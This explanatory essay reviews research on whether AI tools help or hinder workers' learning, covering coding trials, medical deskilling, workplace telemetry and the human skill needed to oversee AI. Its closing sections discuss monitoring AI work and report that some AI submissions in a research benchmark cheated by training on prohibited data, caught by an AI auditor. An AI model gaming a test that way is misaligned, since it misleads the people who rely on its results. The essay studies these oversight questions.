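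The first brief took them 28 minutes, compared with 16 for the control group, and they reported more mental effort and rated the AI as less helpful. Lepine and colleagues associated load with worse work, but they measured how far the AI pulled people away from their task. Kewenig and colleagues asked people how hard the work felt, and some of that effort went into thinking about the task. A good tool could stay on the subject and still make its user think. A firm that judged such a tool by how much its employees liked it, though, might well choose the version that helped them less.

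### Taking the tool away

Neither study measured learning. The finance professionals never did a valuation without ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether those who were most confused also learned the least. Lepine and colleagues suggest they might have, because the theory they use predicts that extraneous load stops novices from building a mental model of the job, and they call for studies that follow people over time. In Kewenig and colleagues' study, people still used AI for the second task, so the results show that they got better at instructing a model for the next few minutes, but not that they could write a better brief alone. Three days later, people who had answered the questions were more likely to remember what their briefs were about (65 percent against 46 percent for the first brief). But only 159 people returned for that test, and remembering a topic doesn't show that someone can do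 the work.

A learning effect is the difference in later, unassisted performance between people randomly given the tool and people not given it. In symbols, if *Y* is a person's score on a task that everyone does without the tool after a period of ordinary work, then

learning effect = average *Y* of those given the tool − average *Y* of those not given it.

Suppose a bank gives a coding assistant to a randomly chosen half of its new developers. While they have it, they score 80 on the quality of their work, and the others score 60. After six months, the bank switches the assistant off for a week and gives everyone the same kind of problem. The assisted group now scores 62 and the others 70. In this invented example, the tool raised performance by 20 points but had a learning effect of −8, which a dashboard of output would not show.

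AI tools can either build skill or erode it. Kewenig and colleagues cite field studies in which AI helped students with homework but hurt their performance in closed-book exams. They also cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. These people put in less effort during practice than others but later wrote better letters without help. A fitness ring that rewarded effort would therefore have given them a lower score despite their better results.

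Beane has recently tended to define skill development as the change in productivity over time, which makes it harder to measure a tool's effect on skill. A developer whose output doubles in a year may have learned a great deal, or her employer may have bought a better AI model. If everyone gets the new model at once, comparing this year's telemetry with last year's won't separate the two effects. His older definition, reliability under pressure, is much better suited to testing people without AI.

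The unassisted test shows what a person can do when the model is wrong or unavailable, and it is practical enough that the researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a trial of this type with programmers. Developers may rarely work without AI again, which is a fair reason to run a further test in which both groups use the same model, to find out who directs it better. The bank experiment already varies the nudges, so the bank could also set occasional problems without AI and see which nudges left people more capable. The developers who choose not to use AI can't serve as a control group, because whatever made them avoid it may also affect how they learn.

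### Who sees the rings?

Telemetry detailed enough to show whether a worker is learning also reveals much else about them. As a precaution, Beane's team runs the first analysis on the developer's machine, and SkillBench knows developers only by coded identifiers. Some of the data then goes to SkillBench's own cloud storage, after software has scrubbed it and people have reviewed it. Beane said in Las Vegas that SkillBench would have to automate most of this review to work at scale. Because there were only nine developers, a manager who knew the team might also be able to guess who was who from the patterns alone.

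SkillBench's *Careers* page describes two products that use the same telemetry, private coaching for individual developers and "workforce architecture intelligence" for executives. Developers would have to trust that the coaching data won't reach executives in a form that identifies individuals. A junior developer who suspects that the data might help decide who keeps their job has good reason to hide what she doesn't know, perhaps by asking her naive questions on a personal phone. She would then look more skilled in the record, and the firm would learn less from it.

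Telemetry would also expose shadow learning. A similar record of robotic surgery would have shown hospitals which residents were operating with too little supervision. Stopping them might have protected patients, but it would also have removed one of the few ways to become competent unless the hospital provided another. A firm that finds shadow learners in its telemetry will likewise have to decide whether to stop them and, if so, whether to give them another way to learn.

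People also change their behavior to suit a measure. In their 2025 version, Lepine and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They were discussing AI benchmarks, but the law also applies to SkillBench's metrics. A developer can lengthen her opening request by pasting in a document, or raise her rate of edits by renaming variables. Weave (2026), a rival measurement company, announced in July that it had raised $13.5 million to fight "tokenmaxxing", the practice of running up AI use for its own sake. Weave profits from making the problem sound large, but any firm that rewards staff for using AI should expect some of it. Private feedback is safer because a developer gains little by gaming a score that only she sees, but the risk grows if managers tie bonuses to the score.

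SkillBench has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they can't see skill without telemetry. It lists Microsoft, with "63K developers", and Commonwealth Bank as paying customers. The 63K figure may describe Microsoft's workforce rather than the number of people SkillBench measures. The bank is both a research site and a client, and SkillBench's two founders co-authored the finance study. Registering the bank experiment in advance helps by making it harder for the researchers to change the question after seeing the results.

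A firm could also begin without SkillBench. Every few months, it could give its juniors a realistic problem to solve with the AI turned off, and have a senior colleague grade the results without knowing which tools each junior normally uses. If the firm had assigned those tools at random, a few days' work would give it an estimate of their effect on learning. Telemetry would be more useful after that, to find out what the juniors who improved had been doing differently.

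## Can people who work with AI still learn enough to check it?

On the podcast How to Be Awesome at Your Job, Beane recommended that juniors start a task with as little instruction as possible and read the manual only after a good struggle. Most corporate training teaches concepts first, and he thinks new employees forget most of them. Ideally an expert is close by, because people can take on more difficulty when someone helps them put their failures in context.

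He also tells learners to study the jobs around their own. The best managers he met while researching warehouses knew the seasons of the business, the agencies that supplied staff, and why the taping machine shook the packages. None of this was strictly their job, but they knew what to do when a load of big jackets arrived in winter.

Beane has condensed his book into two short paragraphs of instructions for AI, which people can paste into ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT then offers harder versions of a task and prompts the user to consider whether they know someone who could help. When Beane wanted code to predict when rocket boosters would land near Santa Barbara, it prompted him to consider connecting with someone local, and he ended up in a club of rocket enthusiasts. He admits that he dismisses these suggestions at least 90 percent of the time, even though he wrote the instructions. A junior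 worker with a deadline will probably dismiss more. Beane thinks the approach would work better if AI companies turned such prompts on by default.

Beane also believes in using AI to attempt things that seem out of reach. According to MIT Sloan, he had undergraduates with little or no coding experience analyze a giant dataset in Python and publish the code. All of them succeeded and "felt incredibly capable", but their success doesn't show that they could have explained the code a week later.

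### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well people understand code they have just written with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs using Trio. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

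The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but chance would rarely produce a gap of either size (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

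These results favor Beane's advice to struggle first. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median participant with AI ran into one. The group without AI also met far more of the errors that come from misunderstanding Trio, and fixing those meant learning ideas that were on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group scored better. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it directly, because they randomized access to the assistant and not the number of errors.

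People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in, so the extra effort of typing didn't seem to help. Beane says he has picked up some coding by watching a model's code appear on the screen, but this finding suggests that watching teaches little unless the viewer also works out what the code does.

The trial can't test the rest of his advice. Nobody had a colleague to ask, and an hour with one library left no time to learn about neighboring jobs. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial is better evidence about programmers picking up a new tool than about beginners learning a profession. They took the quiz within minutes of finishing and didn't need Trio for their own work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because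 agents require even less of the user, but they didn't test one. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, so the company had no commercial reason to want this result.

Some people learned Trio well even with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns of use among 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
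|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
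| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The evidence in this table is too weak for a junior to treat as instructions. The top score is the average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked how the code works might have been more curious and learned more even without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish cause.

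Even the people who used AI carefully may have learned less than they would have without it. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent average of the group without AI. But that group included incurious people too, and its more curious half presumably scored above 67 percent.

There is better evidence that the design of the tool matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Access to ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48 percent but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but it didn't lower exam grades. The researchers decided which version students got, so the students' curiosity can't explain the difference. This supports Beane's wish for better defaults more than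 his advice to change one's own settings.

### Years of practice

Yao's own study uses data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete. Some of them also reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users who hadn't reached the finals, those who practiced more in this style improved less. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 percent of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among finalists. Among ICPC finalists who began competing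 after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, those who had moved further toward the AI style did slightly better in the contest. Relative to finalists who started earlier, a shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, where the average was 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practice better, and the qualifying rounds eliminate the first group. This fits the six patterns in the Trio trial, but the measure of AI use is doubtful. The change in habits doesn't closely match the release dates of Copilot or ChatGPT. On the easiest problems, where AI would be most likely to supply a correct first answer, the newest users were no more likely than the oldest to succeed on their first try.

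Yao also concedes that finalists train with coaches and teammates, which might explain why AI-style practice did them no visible harm. Beane would probably prefer that explanation, because it would mean contact with experts protects people who use AI. The data can't separate the effect of training with others from the effect of the qualifying rounds.

A three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Yao also describes, suggests that AI can help some junior patent lawyers and hurt others. When the lawyers later worked without AI, seniors who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but their work was more often either poor or good, so a firm that looked only at the average would miss the effect.

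### From skill to oversight

In his interviews with Korte and How to Be Awesome at Your Job, Beane argues for preserving human skill mainly because it supports future productivity. He doesn't discuss human oversight, meaning people's ability to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. His closest example is of warehouse managers who understood the operation well enough to cope with surprises. Other writers have linked human skill to oversight.

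The argument goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. The operator then gets little practice at running the plant by hand, though emergencies demand more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned on the manual one, and that their successors would not have. She suggested regular turns at manual control, or practice on simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen. Senior surgeons made a similar complaint to Beane about robotic simulators.

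The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the argument to regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which assumes that competent people are available to do it. They stay competent through practice, but AI now does the work that used to give them that practice.

Shen and Tamkin make the same case for software. Their quiz tested debugging, code reading and concepts rather than code writing, because they think people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. The largest gap between the groups was in debugging, which is worrying. But the participants took a quiz rather than reviewing an AI's work. A more direct test would give both groups AI-written programs with planted faults and count how many each group caught.

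The programmers in the Trio trial failed to acquire a skill, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

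That is a large drop for experienced staff, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasted. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI. That matters when the AI is unavailable, but it is only indirect evidence of how well they would catch the AI's mistakes.

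Skilled people aren't automatically good at checking AI. Jussupow and colleagues (2021), whose work Yao cites, found that both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. Often the doctors had monitored the system or their own reasoning poorly. A hospital that keeps its doctors in practice still has to give them time, and some reason, to question the AI's advice.

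### What if AI outgrows its checkers?

The case for preserving skill assumes that someone with enough skill can check an AI's work. But AI might become so capable that even experts can't tell when it is wrong, or so reliable that checking it wastes their time. Beane's answer, given to Korte in July 2026, is that AI can execute on taste and problem selection but can't originate them. If he is right, people would keep an important role however good AI became at everything else.

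Evidence published in October weakens that answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. Everyone had a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent did the programming, so the test measured judgment rather than coding skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

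TasteVal covers only part of what Beane means by taste, because the models didn't have to pick the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify the finished work by originality. By its classification, no submission from the experts or the models had a major component missing from the published literature. The experts mostly combined known methods, so they didn't originate anything either, if originating means inventing.

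A test from Anthropic comes closer to problem selection. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a model by how often it picks the proposal experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time, so experts sometimes differ. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and people chose among them, which is nearly the reverse of Beane's division of labor.

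Another common answer is that someone must still set the goals and take responsibility for the results. No benchmark can refute this, because it is a claim about how society should assign responsibility, but making a person responsible for work doesn't make her able to judge it. The surgical residents Beane studied graduated with full legal authority to operate robots that some of them could barely use. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who validates work he may not be able to do himself, and warn that AI seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs where people used to develop the judgment this requires.

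Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. They surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft in August 2026, and about one in eight described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents and setting standards for them. The survey asked what AI had newly enabled people to do, so it can't show how many of them can no longer judge the work they approve.

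There is also evidence that people will need to preserve different skills from the ones they use now. The strongest experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Someone who designs experiments less efficiently than an AI could still catch an error by asking whether the AI's result is just noise. Models also seem to depend on being told what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the older Claude Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect remembering a programming language's syntax to matter less than designing systems.

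People can also use AI to help them check AI. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every run for cheating, then confirmed by hand each case it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data the rules prohibited. Confirming such a violation takes much less skill and time than finding it among hundreds of runs. But a person who looks only at flagged runs will miss any cheating the auditor missed, so somebody still has to be able to examine a sample of the rest without AI.

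Nobody knows how long people will be able to check AI's work. A model that fails to repeat its experiments could learn to do so fairly soon, and a junior who had specialized in catching that mistake would then need to learn something else. If AI becomes too advanced for people to check at all, training juniors better won't solve the problem, and organizations will have to decide whether to give work where mistakes are dangerous to systems that nobody can check.
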